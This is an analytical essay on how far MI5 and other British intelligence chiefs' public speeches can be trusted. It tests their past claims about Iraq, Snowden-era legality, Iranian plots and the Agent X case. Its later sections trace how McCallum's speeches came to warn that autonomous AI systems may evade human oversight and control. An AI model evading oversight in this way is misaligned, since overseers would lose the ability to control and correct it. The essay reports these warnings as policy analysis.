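A speech is harder to interpret than a private message because the reader can't be sure whom each sentence was meant to influence, and so can't allow for it. McCallum said in 2025 that Russian attempts to spread violence and division online were "largely unsuccessful". If he was addressing the ministers who set MI5's budget, the admission is credible because it weakens the case for more money. But it also reassures the public and denies Moscow a success, and he might have said it for those reasons even if the attempts had done some damage. The Gibraltar Chronicle's *MI5 chief says ‘true whole-of-society effort’ needed to counter terror threats* quotes a similarly ambiguous line about Russian trolls from the 2026 speech: "Their trolls aren't geniuses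 by the way." The remark both discourages the public from being impressed by the trolls and shows the trolls that he isn't impressed.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second listener can make a speaker more or less believable. A company that tells investors it is thriving may be lying, but it is less likely to lie if the trade union about to ask for a pay rise can hear. In other cases, the second listener's presence stops the first from believing a message they would have believed in private. Chiefs are probably more careful with figures because the ISC and foreign services are listening, whereas the presence of adversaries makes them vaguer about nearly everything else.

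The 2025 passage on autonomous AI contains phrases that would suit different audiences. "I am, on the whole, a tech optimist" would please companies and any minister who wants AI to bring growth. The remark that "you would expect organisations like MI5" to be thinking about this would suit the public and Parliament, and "We're on the case" could reassure almost anybody. A listener cannot tell whether McCallum hedged the passage because MI5 considers the danger remote or because he did not want to upset a particular audience. If he had written privately to the Home Secretary, she would know which, or could ask him.

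### Why governments reveal intelligence

Research on deliberate disclosure helps explain what gets into a speech. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson note that a government can rally others by revealing that another state is breaking the rules, for instance by building a secret nuclear plant, but may lose its source. They argue that governments share more when an international body can receive the information and keep it confidential. Public speeches offer no such protection, so they are a poor place to reveal anything that depends on a delicate source.

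Governments sometimes publish secrets to make an adversary change course, which Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman call "coercive disclosure". The best-known case came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when the American and British governments published much of what they knew about Moscow's plans. The Foreign Office named a former Ukrainian MP whom it said the Kremlin was considering to lead a puppet government. The disclosures did not prevent the invasion, but they were specific enough for outsiders to check against events within weeks, and the main claim proved right. In Engelsberg Ideas, Lomas cites the episode as proof that the services are well placed to share their assessments with the public.

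McCallum's remarks about Iran belong partly to this tradition. He announced the number of plots and recalled that fourteen nations had jointly condemned Iran's behaviour, which gave Iran more to lose by continuing. But coercive disclosure needs an adversary who is listening and has something to lose. His passage on autonomous AI has no such adversary, because no foreign government is behind the danger he described. With that passage, he could hope to influence AI developers and the ministers and officials who might regulate them.

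### The lobby argument

The journalism academic Paul Lashmar (2018), in *From silence to primary definer*, gives a less flattering account of why intelligence people speak. He argues that Britain now has an "intelligence lobby" of former chiefs and the politicians and lawyers who once oversaw them. By a lobby he means people who share basic assumptions and "campaign for specific narratives with shared desired outcomes", even if they do not coordinate. He borrows the term "primary definers" from the sociologist Stuart Hall and his colleagues for people whom journalists consult first and who can therefore settle what a story is about before anyone else speaks.

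Lashmar tested this on the three years after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American signals intelligence agency, began revealing how much communications data the agency and GCHQ collected. He chose eight people from about thirty candidates. Five had led MI5, MI6 or GCHQ: Jonathan Evans, Iain Lobban, David Omand, John Sawers and John Scarlett. The other three had been overseers, Hazel Blears and Malcolm Rifkind on the ISC and Lord Carlile as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. He searched Nexis, a newspaper database, across 1,070 British publications, counted how often articles mentioned or quoted each person, and then read the articles from the Snowden period closely.

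He looked for frames, meaning ways of presenting an issue that favour a particular diagnosis or remedy, and found six that the group kept using: that the services needed more legal powers, that Snowden had done wrong and caused damage, that adequate surveillance required some loss of privacy, that the services were effective, that oversight of them was effective, and that public access to encryption was hampering their work. Commentators outside the intelligence world used at least seven others that none of the eight people proposed, for example that Snowden's leak may have been justified, that the services had exceeded their powers in the past, or that they should not receive extra money during austerity.

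The agreement is striking, but the study has weaknesses. Lashmar describes his counts as "indicative rather than precise", and at least one must be wrong. The accepted version of the paper lists 932 articles quoting Rifkind after he left the ISC but only 144 mentioning him, while the text says the press hardly quoted him by then. The counts give only mixed support to the idea that chiefs speak out more after they retire. Newspapers quoted Omand twice during his senior career and 97 times in the eleven years after it, but they quoted Evans 406 times in his six years as head of MI5 and 41 times in the next three. Lashmar sorted the frames himself and mentions no second reader who checked them.

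Sorting statements by frame can also hide disagreement. Lashmar gives a speech by Evans as his example of a chief complaining about encryption, but the headline of the article he cites for it reports Evans saying that "backdoors" into encrypted systems were not the answer. Many people would expect a lobbyist for the services to want backdoors.

More basically, people may be unanimous either because they are promoting the same interests or because they have seen the same secret evidence and it supports one conclusion. Lashmar's data cannot separate these explanations. He points to results such as the growth of the services' joint budget from just under £1.8 billion in 2007/08 to an expected £3 billion or so in 2019/20, and the wide surveillance powers that Parliament granted in 2016. But he concedes that a direct connection is hard to prove, and terrorist attacks in those years might have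 led ministers to spend more without any persuasion. He also concludes that, outside the services, the group is probably a loose confederation rather than an organised body.

Lomas calls the lobby view "misguided", without naming Lashmar or discussing his data. He argues that secrecy makes intelligence work seem glamorous and encourages conspiracy theories, and that chiefs help correct both by explaining their work. He also thinks the public trusts chiefs more than politicians to deliver such messages. He quotes Mike Burgess, head of Australia's domestic security service, who said media work was about "Threat, Trust and Team", meaning that chiefs warn of dangers, explain what their services do and attract recruits.

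This is a good defence of letting chiefs speak, but Lashmar does not ask for their silence. He complains that intelligence figures try to steer the public debate and seldom respond to criticism in it. Lomas's "Threat" could also describe what a lobby does. Neither of them shows that chiefs are insincere. The fairest reading of their exchange is that chiefs sincerely hold similar views, and that listeners should allow for a lean towards their services' interests.

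This means treating McCallum's concern in the AI passages as real but slightly exaggerated. Lashmar's sample is little help in judging how exaggerated it is, because none of the eight people in it was head of MI5 during the Snowden period, and they were discussing a subject on which the services wanted a new law. McCallum asked for no new law or money in the 2025 passage on autonomous AI, though he may have been thinking of MI5's future role.

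### How the AI passages travelled

Most headlines about the MI5 chief's October 2025 speech did not mention AI. Reuters' *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025), carried by Al-Monitor, left it out of the headline. So did CNN's *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025), which led on the 35 per cent rise in state-threat suspects. The few sentences on autonomous AI came late in a long speech, and people interested in the subject had to look for them.

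Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, put down a question for debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, asking what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" in view of McCallum's warning. He quoted McCallum's words accurately but changed their context. McCallum had said that MI5 needed to "scope out" potential future risks from autonomous systems, which is a plan to study them. Fairfax presented this as a warning that there "are" such risks.

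The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, quoted McCallum's passage on AI with all its hedges in its paper for the debate. It took its account of how people might lose control of AI from the 2025 *International AI safety report*, and recorded that experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. It also described proposals for legislation from research and campaign groups. McCallum's words gave peers a respectable reason to raise the matter, but the paper's technical evidence came from other sources.

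The trade body techUK, which represents technology companies, summarised the speech for its members in *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*. The summary mentions "future risks associated with non-human, autonomous AI systems" but omits McCallum's word "potential" and, more importantly, his point that such systems might evade human oversight and control, so a reader would not know what the risks were. On misuse, techUK went further than McCallum, writing that MI5 had seen "a significant rise" in states' use of AI. Members whose own products might escape control therefore learned more about hostile states than about that possibility. The Hull and Humber Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, reprinted the whole speech on its website, so its members could read exactly what McCallum had said.

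A year later AI had reached the headlines. Reuters put it in the title of its summary, which NDTV ran as *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*, and Egypt Independent ran CNN's story as *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). The CNN headline is about misuse, with AI making familiar enemies more dangerous. Reuters did include McCallum's remark that people have never faced an actor smarter than themselves, but in NDTV's version the quotation ends by saying that this deserves "the serious attention it is getting". According to LBC, McCallum's next words were "including in MI5", the only part of the quotation that tells an outsider anything about the service.

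Russian state media told their audiences even less. The state broadcaster's report, Shafirko's *Глава британской MI5 заявил о росте угроз безопасности из-за ИИ* (2026), covers cyber attacks, personalised propaganda, terrorists' use of AI, drones and biological weapons. It omits the passage on the alignment problem and everything McCallum said about Russia. Links on the same page lead to stories about people losing control of AI, so the subject was not taboo. Shafirko attributes the quotations to MI5's press office and may have worked from a shorter text. The news agency TASS did report that McCallum had called Russia "aggressor number one". According to 1news.az's *MI5 chief calls Russia Britain's "aggressor number one"* (2026), TASS also counted six mentions of Russia, eight of Iran, four of China and eleven of AI in the published speech. It described all eleven mentions of AI as about malicious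 use, although McCallum had separately discussed the risks posed by AI itself.

In Lithuania, a NATO member bordering Russian territory, Diena.lt's *MI5 vadovas* reported both the warning about an actor smarter than people and the creation of AITAC.

Western commentators also responded mainly to McCallum's remarks about misuse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith welcomed AITAC and praised McCallum for recognising what AI could do "in the hands of bad actors". Her main criticism was that he made only passing references to the social media algorithms that draw young people into extremism. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, was harsher, saying that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie" and giving AI-assisted terrorists and bioweapons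 as examples. McCallum had tried to head off such comparisons in 2025 by saying that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Adler's comparison a year later was prompted by his warnings about terrorists, the more conventional part of what he said about AI.

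## Earlier speeches checked against what came out later

Some of the chiefs' older speeches are easier to judge than McCallum's remarks on autonomous AI, because inquiries, trials, leaks and lawsuits have since revealed part of what the services knew at the time.

### Plots, suspects and Iraq in 2006

In *The international terrorist threat to the UK*, a speech at Queen Mary on 9 November 2006, Manningham-Buller (2006) said MI5 and the police were dealing with some 200 networks, which included more than 1,600 identified people "actively engaged in plotting, or facilitating, terrorist acts here and overseas". She put the number of plots at "nearer thirty" and said the services and the police had thwarted five major conspiracies since the London bombings of July 2005.

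Trials later confirmed part of what she said. She asked her listeners to imagine a plot to bring down several passenger aircraft. Three months earlier, police had arrested a group of men on suspicion of planning such a plot, and she could not discuss them before their trial. In September 2009 a jury convicted three of them of conspiring to blow up airliners. This was probably one of her five conspiracies, but she named none of them, so outsiders cannot match the rest to court cases.

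Her larger totals are harder to test. RUSI's *MI5’s assessment of the terrorist threat in the UK*, a commentary from a defence think tank, treated the thirty plots as a grave concern because "if anyone should understand the full security picture in the UK, it is her". That is a reason to trust her but does not verify the number. Pipes (2007), an American commentator, quotes a *Sunday Telegraph* report from the following February that the authorities had found up to 12 plots "of all kinds" since the bombings, twice as many as they had made public. This second-hand press figure is weak evidence. It fits her five major conspiracies but is hard to reconcile with her thirty plots, unless she was counting plots at a much earlier stage.

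The number of suspects also depends on how they are defined. In November 2007 her successor, Jonathan Evans, said the total had reached at least 2,000. He described them as people who posed a direct threat because of their support for terrorism, a looser description than her "actively engaged in plotting, or facilitating", so some of the increase may come from the change of wording.

Her remark about Iraq can be checked more thoroughly. She said the video wills of British suicide bombers showed several motives, among them their view of British foreign policy as anti-Muslim, "in particular the UK's involvement in Iraq and Afghanistan". She had already said the threat began before either war, and she did not say that invading Iraq had made Britain less safe.

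The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), in which the heads of the services and other senior officials agree assessments for ministers, warned the government about this on 10 February 2003, before the invasion. In *International Terrorism* (2003), which the government later declassified with some passages removed, the committee judged that the risk of Al Qaeda attacks on the UK would increase after any attack on Iraq. It also expected the threat from other Islamist groups and individuals to "increase significantly", partly because of anger among Muslim communities in the West.

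The public learned the gist that September, when the ISC (2003) summarised the assessment in its report on intelligence about Iraqi weapons. The committee had also asked Tony Blair, then Prime Minister, about the danger that weapons would reach terrorists if the regime collapsed. He conceded that attacking Iraq might end up "provoking the very thing you were trying to avoid", but thought it riskier to leave the country alone. The forecast was therefore already public when Manningham-Buller spoke three years later, and she added that the bombers themselves were citing the war.

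She went much further after she retired. In the transcript of her July 2010 evidence to the official Iraq Inquiry, *Baroness Manningham-Buller* (2010), a member asked how far the conflict had worsened the terrorist threat, and she answered, "Substantially." She said that by 2004 MI5 had more leads than it could pursue. In 2003 she had asked the Prime Minister to double her budget, a request she connected with Iraq. She thought 70 or 80 British citizens had gone to Iraq to fight British forces, but said she would have to check.

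Hindsight may colour a retired official's memory of an unpopular war, so her account is credible mainly because it agrees with documents written at the time. These include the JIC assessment and her March 2002 letter to the Home Office, declassified on the day she gave evidence, in which she described the direct threat from Iraqi agents as limited. She also admitted that MI5's early assessments had not recognised how the conflict would affect British citizens.

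She told the inquiry that she needed the Home Secretary's approval for any public speech. John Reid, who then held the post, discussed the passage on Iraq with her, agreed that she should say it and cleared the text. Practice in 2006 was therefore stricter than the Security Service Act required. It is not publicly known whether McCallum works under the same rule. If he does, a minister may have agreed even to a passage that is awkward for the government.

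The most important omission in Manningham-Buller's speech concerned the 2005 bombings, which she said had "interrupted tragically" a run of domestic success. In early 2004, while investigating another plot, MI5 officers had watched and photographed two of the four bombers, Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, but had not made them a priority. The ISC had already reported in May 2006 that the two men had come to MI5's notice, but the details emerged only in April 2007, when the trial over the other plot ended. She had a good legal reason to omit those details, because the trial was still in progress when she spoke. Even so, the speech gave her audience a better impression of MI5's record than the full facts supported.

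### Assurances of legality after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish the documents Edward Snowden had taken, and ministers and chiefs replied that the British services obeyed the law. Andrew Parker gave his first public speech as Director General of MI5 on 8 October, at the Royal United Services Institute. He said it was "utter nonsense" that the services monitored everyone and browsed at will through people's private lives. He said that the law required MI5 to concentrate on people who intended harm, and that independent overseers inspected its controls. A month later Iain Lobban, the Director of GCHQ, told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee at a televised hearing that his staff did not listen to the calls or read the emails of the great majority of people.

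Parker did not mention that MI5 had been collecting records of the country's communications in bulk since 2005, through secret directions that ministers gave to telecommunications companies under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. MI5 also held bulk personal datasets, such as the electoral register, which mostly cover people of no interest to it.

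The ISC disclosed the datasets in March 2015. On 4 November, Theresa May, then Home Secretary, publicly acknowledged the collection of communications data when she presented draft surveillance legislation. The campaign group Privacy International challenged both practices before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the services.

On 17 October 2016 the tribunal ruled that both practices had breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights until the government publicly acknowledged them. The convention allows a state to interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which means that people must be able to foresee roughly how officials may use their powers. People could not have foreseen from the 1984 Act that ministers were using it in this way. The tribunal was also not satisfied that oversight of the communications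 data had been adequate until after July 2015. But it accepted that section 94 permitted the collection under domestic law, and that the arrangements complied with the convention once they were public. In February 2015 it had ruled similarly on data that GCHQ received from American surveillance programmes.

Parker's assurances were therefore partly wrong about the law, but they misled people more by what they left out. MI5 officers were not reading everybody's messages, but most listeners would have concluded from his speech that the service did not hold records of everybody's calls, when it held call records on a very large scale. His remark about browsing was also too sweeping, since the ISC reported in 2015 that all three services had disciplined staff, and dismissed some, for improperly looking up personal information in the datasets.

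He probably believed what he said about legality, because ministers had signed the directions and nobody had yet challenged them in court. The tribunal later found the practice unlawful largely because it was secret. Any chief in his position could therefore have given a fully accurate assurance only by revealing the practice, which would have gone a long way towards making it lawful.

The chiefs' claims about the value of such data have held up better. In August 2016 David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined secret case files with a small team and concluded that MI5 had a proven need for bulk communications data. No comparable public review has tested Parker's claim that Snowden had done enormous damage.

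### Counting Iranian plots

McCallum has given a figure for Iranian activity in every update since 2022, but he has changed what he counts.

| Update | What he counted | Period | Public cases that may match |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | At least 10 potential threats to kidnap or kill | January to November 2022 | None |
| October 2024 | 20 plots presenting potentially lethal threats | Since January 2022 | One conviction, one stabbing and one alleged plot that led to sanctions |
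| October 2025 | More than 20 potentially lethal plots | About twelve months | One prosecution |
| October 2026 | More than 50 arrests in Iran-linked operations | Twelve months | Several, including two men charged over an alleged plot in Manchester |

Most of the public cases involve Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in London. In December 2023 a jury convicted Magomed-Husejn Dovtaev, who had filmed the security at its offices, of collecting information useful to terrorists. In January 2024 the UK and the United States imposed sanctions on members of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) over an alleged plot to kill two of its presenters. Attackers stabbed another presenter, Pouria Zeraati, in March 2024, and prosecutors later charged two Romanian men. In May 2025 they charged three Iranians under the National Security Act with assisting Iranian intelligence.

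About four cases can therefore be compared with the more than forty plots McCallum reported between 2022 and 2025. Even these cases may not be among the plots he meant, and the jury in Dovtaev's case did not have to decide whether Iran had sent him.

A low rate of matching does not show that McCallum exaggerated, because MI5 can often defeat a plot by warning the target or having a suspect refused entry, while the people who gave the orders stay in Iran. In a July 2025 report on Iran, the ISC counted at least 15 attempts at murder or kidnap in the UK between the start of 2022 and August 2023, when its evidence ended. That count is a partial check because it falls between McCallum's figures of ten and twenty, although the committee presumably got it from the services.

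The trend is less certain than the totals. If MI5 saw ten threats in the first ten months of 2022, it saw only about ten more in the next two years, and then more than twenty in one year. Iran may have stepped up its efforts, or MI5 may have started using "potentially lethal" for plots such as arson that it would not have counted in 2022. In 2022 McCallum spoke of "ambitions to kidnap or even kill", which sounds narrower and more tentative than a plot. He has not published a definition of "potentially lethal".

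His terrorism figures have a similar problem. In three successive updates, he reported 37 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2017, 43 since March 2017, and 19 since the start of 2020. Each number may be right, but the start date changed each time, so readers cannot work out how many plots there were in the latest year.

The 2026 figure is easier to check because an arrest is a definite event, even if police later release the suspect without charge. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iranian ‘aggression’ in UK targets Jews, says MI5 boss* (2026) quotes him as saying that IRGC members "sat" behind the group that had claimed arson attacks on Jewish targets that spring. Ynetnews' *MI5 reports 50-plus arrests in Iran-linked UK operations* (2026) reports that he also cited two Iranian nationals charged over an alleged plot against Manchester's Jewish community. These claims may be tested at trial,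 unlike the ten threats of 2022.

McCallum was more cautious than the Prime Minister about an incident at RAF Fairford, an air base that American bombers had used against Iran. He declined to give details because investigations were continuing. The day before the update, Burnham said the IRGC had "almost certainly" directed the incident, according to CBS News' *Iran shifts focus to "harder targets, like military sites"*. Counter-terrorism police said only that it "may be" the work of proxies, who might not know whom they were working for.

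### The Beth case

In the Beth case, MI5 officers made false claims about their own service's conduct. The case concerns a neo-Nazi informant, known in court as Agent X, who attacked his partner with a machete. In 2020 an MI5 officer tried to talk a BBC journalist out of publishing a story and, by telephone, confirmed to him that the man was an agent. This departed from the "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy, and nobody had properly authorised it.

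In 2022, when the government sought an injunction to stop the BBC naming the man, a deputy director of MI5 known as Witness A gave evidence that the service had kept to the policy. MI5 repeated this to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where the partner, known as Beth, had brought a claim, and to the High Court when she sought a review of the tribunal's decision. McCallum himself told the BBC's Director-General in a call that its original story was inaccurate, according to Gazeta's *Serviço secreto britânico mentiu à Justiça para proteger espião neonazista*, a Portuguese version of the BBC's own report. The BBC says the story was accurate.

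The journalist had recorded one of the calls, which disproved MI5's account. In February 2025 McCallum apologised for what he called "incorrect information", according to Dawn's *MI5 chief apologises for perjury over BBC report on agent* (2025). Three High Court judges ruled on 2 July in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025). The Home Secretary, Cooper (2025), told Parliament they had found that MI5 misled the court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers. They also found serious flaws in MI5's own investigations of what went wrong. The tribunal gave its unanimous judgment, *Beth v Security Service* (2025), at the end of that month. Its president asked the Commissioner to help investigate, according to *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement*, by Beth's lawyers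 at the Centre for Women's Justice. In September the Prime Minister ordered a new inquiry under Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner.

McCallum affirmed his support for accountability and oversight the next month, in his 2025 update, while the inquiry was under way. MI5 lists the speech on its website under "Accountability", among other topics. In March 2026, the Accountability list did not include the apology he had made eight months before the speech. It would have been improper for him to pre-empt Goldring's findings, but listeners could not learn from a general statement of support for oversight how MI5 had treated its overseers.

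His next statement came on 17 March 2026, when MI5 settled Beth's claim "without admission of liability". In *Director General MI5 Statement*, McCallum (2026) apologised to her for distress caused by "MI5 mistakes". He said the service had relied on incorrect evidence and that its record keeping had fallen well short of the standard it expected.

IPCO's summary of Goldring's report, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), lists "serious and systemic failures". The officer who had spoken to the BBC knew what he had done and never reported it, and others in MI5 knew too. The file on Agent X contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?*, Goldring wrote of false evidence "based on lies" and a "cascade of dishonesty", whereas two earlier reviews had put the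 false evidence down to muddle and poor memory. He also found that another officer had in effect shut down the team that handled Agent X when its members tried to say that the policy had been broken.

McCallum may not have known all this in March. Goldring's draft was due at about the time of the settlement, and the Commissioner did not submit the final report until July. But McCallum had already known for more than a year that the evidence was false, and he was still calling it "incorrect". He used stronger language only as others established more. In September 2026 MI5's barrister told the High Court that the service accepted the findings "without reservation", according to JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*. On 3 November the court decided that contempt proceedings against any officer, McCallum or MI5 would not be in the public interest, though police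 could still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. McCallum then spoke of "MI5's serious failures" and repeated his apology to Beth, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026).

Witness A's statement to the court was false, although it had safeguards that a speech lacks. MI5's lawyers prepared it for judges who would act on it, the other side's lawyers were trying to disprove it, and a person who knowingly makes a false statement can be punished. Spence's and Fearon's reasoning about costly signals implies that it should have been more reliable than a speech. But penalties deter only people who know they are saying something false, and Witness A was relaying what colleagues had told the service. Goldring faulted him for overstating his own knowledge.

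This weakness applies to speeches as well. A chief cannot read every file and depends on a chain of officers, some of whom may want to hide a mistake, so he can repeat a falsehood in good faith. Outside oversight did not catch MI5's false claim in time either. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Office* describes how inspectors originally concluded that MI5 had departed from NCND, but MI5 wrongly assured them that it had not.

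The case shows that McCallum and his staff can be unreliable about their own service, above all on matters that NCND keeps outsiders from checking. It is much weaker evidence of how MI5 describes its adversaries. Nobody in it invented a threat, and it doesn't show that McCallum's account of Russian sabotage is false.

### Which claims held up

The chiefs' most reliable claims have been about events and named adversaries. Courts have confirmed the airline plot and the work of Russia's proxies, and the claim that Al Qaeda meant to attack Britain was correct. Juries, foreign services and journalists can check such claims, so a chief who made one up would risk exposure. The chiefs' counts of plots are harder to assess. No published evidence shows that any count was false, but outsiders have confirmed only a fraction of the plots, and the definitions used in the counts have changed.

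Claims about a service's own conduct and limits have a worse record. Parker's account of the law and MI5's account of NCND both did not hold up when judges examined them. Chiefs do admit limits in general terms, as Manningham-Buller did in 2006 when she said MI5 would not be able to investigate "nearly enough of the problem". But they seldom volunteer a particular failure, and one usually comes out only through an inquiry or a lawsuit.

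Chiefs have also warned of dangers that did not arrive. In 2006 Manningham-Buller said that "tomorrow's threat may include" chemical, bacteriological and even nuclear weapons. Four years later she told the Iraq Inquiry that terrorists' efforts to obtain such materials had so far been "low-grade and not very professional". Because she had said only "may", she had not been wrong, but her listeners had learned little about how likely the danger was. McCallum's 2025 warning about autonomous AI was similar. It gave no count and named no adversary, so the chiefs' better record on counts and named adversaries is little help in judging it.

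The speeches have left things out more often than they have been outright wrong. In its 2003 report, the ISC described how an omission in the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons could mislead people. The dossier was not a chief's speech, but the whole JIC had endorsed it. It claimed four times that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this referred to battlefield munitions. The ISC called this omission "unhelpful to an understanding of this issue".

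The committee also concluded that the dossier was based on the assessments then available. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq. The assessments had been wrong, and the ISC had not discovered this despite seeing the secret material. An outsider who proved that a speech matched the service's formal assessment would still not know whether the assessment was true.

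This evidence comes from unrepresentative cases. Inquiries, leaks and lawsuits usually follow a failure or a scandal, so the statements about the services' conduct that outsiders can check are likely to be less accurate than average. Checkable statements about threats are probably more accurate than average, because a trial may confirm a real plot, but nobody announces it when a plot MI5 counted turns out to be idle talk. Many plots fall between these two cases, including most of the Iranian ones, and never become public.

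What comes out also depends on chance. If the journalist had not recorded his call with MI5, the courts might still believe that the service had kept to NCND. Even now, the public knows only part of what happened, because the closed version of Goldring's report went only to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary, the High Court and the president of the tribunal.

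## How the chiefs' words on AI moved from adversaries towards autonomous systems

The chiefs of all three services were talking about AI years before McCallum raised the possibility of systems that evade human control. They described it as something their own officers could use, or something hostile states and terrorists would use against Britain. McCallum's last two updates discuss risks from AI itself as well as from adversaries who use it, and he gave adversaries more room in 2026 than the year before. There is no good evidence that the chiefs of MI6 and GCHQ have also turned their attention to risks from AI itself.

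### The record from 2018 to 2026

AI was not a main subject in McCallum's early updates. He opened his 2020 address with terrorism and hostile activity by states. MI5's summary of his 2021 address lists state threats, terrorism, the service's drive to learn, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and encryption. Its summary of his 2022 update names terrorism and challenges from Russia, China and Iran. techUK's summary of his October 2024 update, *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), leads with terrorism and autocratic states' efforts to harm the UK. Summaries leave things out, so he may have mentioned AI in passing in any of these years.

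When the government announced Ken McCallum's appointment as head of MI5 in March 2020, newspapers reported that he wanted the service to work more closely with private companies on AI. In California in October 2023, he warned that terrorists and hostile states could use AI to build bombs, spread propaganda or disrupt elections.

The table lists the chiefs' main public statements. It includes one GCHQ paper and one newspaper article because they set out the services' thinking about AI more fully than most speeches of those years.

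| Date | Speaker | What was said | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Younger, MI6, St Andrews | Human intelligence will matter more in an age of AI | Service's own work |
| October 2020 | McCallum, MI5 update | Terrorism and hostile states | AI not a main subject |
| February 2021 | Fleming, GCHQ, paper on AI ethics | GCHQ can use AI against trafficking, child abuse and disinformation | Service's own use |
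| July 2021 | McCallum, MI5 update | State threats, terrorism, encryption | AI not a main subject |
| November 2021 | Moore, MI6, London | Adversaries are investing heavily in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology | Rivalry with hostile states |
| November 2022 | McCallum, MI5 update | Terrorism, Russia, China, Iran | AI not a main subject |
| July 2023 | Moore, MI6, Prague | Officers use AI to support their judgement, but human agents reach secrets it cannot | Service's own use |
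| October 2023 | McCallum, MI5, California | Terrorists and states could use AI for bombs, propaganda and election interference | Misuse |
| September 2024 | Moore, with the director of the CIA, *Financial Times* article | Both services use generative AI to summarise and sift information | Service's own use |
| October 2024 | McCallum, MI5 update | Terrorism and aggression by states | AI not a main subject |
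| September 2025 | Moore, MI6, Istanbul | A dark-web portal for people who want to pass secrets to MI6 | Service's own technology, not AI |
| October 2025 | Keast-Butler, GCHQ, London conference | AI makes it easier for less skilled attackers to do harm | Misuse |
| 16 October 2025 | McCallum, MI5 update | Terrorists and states use AI, MI5 uses it too, and autonomous systems may one day evade control | Misuse, own use, loss of control |
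| December 2025 | Metreweli, MI6, London | AI, biotechnology and quantum computing are changing conflict, and some algorithms are becoming as powerful as states | Misuse, and who controls technology |
| 13 October 2026 | McCallum, MI5 update | AI helps attackers and may change the stakes on bioweapons, and the alignment problem deserves serious attention | Misuse, loss of control |

Before October 2025, all of these statements on AI concerned what people would do with it. McCallum's list of misuses that month largely repeated what he had said in California two years earlier about weapons, propaganda and elections, and only his passage on autonomous systems was new.

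### October 2025

McCallum turned to AI about three-quarters of the way through his 2025 speech, after covering terrorism, Russia, Iran, China and advice to businesses on protecting themselves. He called AI "one last risk I can't ignore", and followed it only with remarks on MI5's trouble in the courts and closing thanks to staff. The AI passage was 293 words out of roughly 2,750, a little over a tenth of the speech.

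Of those words, 28 introduced the subject, 28 dealt with terrorists and hostile states, 87 with the benefits of AI and MI5's own use of it, and 150 with autonomous systems. He therefore gave more than five times as many words to autonomous systems, a risk he described as a future possibility, as to the misuse that was already happening.

This was partly because the misuse needed little explanation, as his audience had heard similar claims before. He said plainly, in the present tense, that would-be terrorists "already try to harness" AI and that state actors "exploit" it. He hedged much more about autonomous systems, saying MI5 needed to "scope out" risks he called "potential" and "future", from systems that "may" evade human oversight and control. He was announcing a study and reported no results from it.

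He led into this with a play on words. He said MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating "our human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", and in the next sentence he turned to "non-human" systems. The wordplay made the new subject sound like a continuation of MI5's old work, although these systems, unlike even the cruellest adversary, are not people.

Near the end of the passage, McCallum said that AI may never "mean" us harm but could still cause it. This remark departs further than any other in the passage from the way chiefs normally talk about threats. Analysts usually judge a threat by an adversary's intent and capability, and many of MI5's methods, such as recruiting informants and reading suspects' messages, are ways of finding out what people intend. Those methods are much less useful if a system can do serious harm without anyone intending it, though McCallum did not spell this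 out.

His disclaimers about hype, Hollywood and his own optimism take up 34 words, more than he gave to terrorists and hostile states together.

He was oddly indirect about work in progress. He said listeners "would expect" MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be "thinking deeply" about what defending the country might require in the years ahead, which left them to infer that this was happening. "We're on the case" is more direct, but it leaves unclear whether he meant the study of autonomous systems or AI risks in general. He left MI6 out of the sentence about "thinking deeply", although a few lines earlier he had named it among the services that could benefit from AI.

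Some press reports made the passage sound firmer than it was. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reported that British spies "have begun work on tackling" the potential risk from rogue systems, which is a later stage than the scoping out described in the speech. Insurance Journal stayed closer to the speech, reporting that AI systems acting without human control "could one day" pose a security threat.

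### October 2026

By the following October, AI had a more settled place in the speech. McCallum organised much of his 2026 update around resilience, meaning the country's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations describes three kinds: systemic, which covers critical infrastructure; societal, which covers attempts to divide the public; and technological, where he placed AI. According to the Icelandic outlet DV's *Yfirmaður MI5 varar við hættulegum tímum* (2026), this is part of a strand of MI5's work called "Protect". The Egyptian news site El Balad (2026), relaying *Politico*, reports that resilience will become a high priority for the service alongside countering terrorism and hostile states.

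AI still came last of the three, but he now presented it as part of one of MI5's main tasks. In 2025 he had treated it as a leftover subject at the end of a speech about other things.

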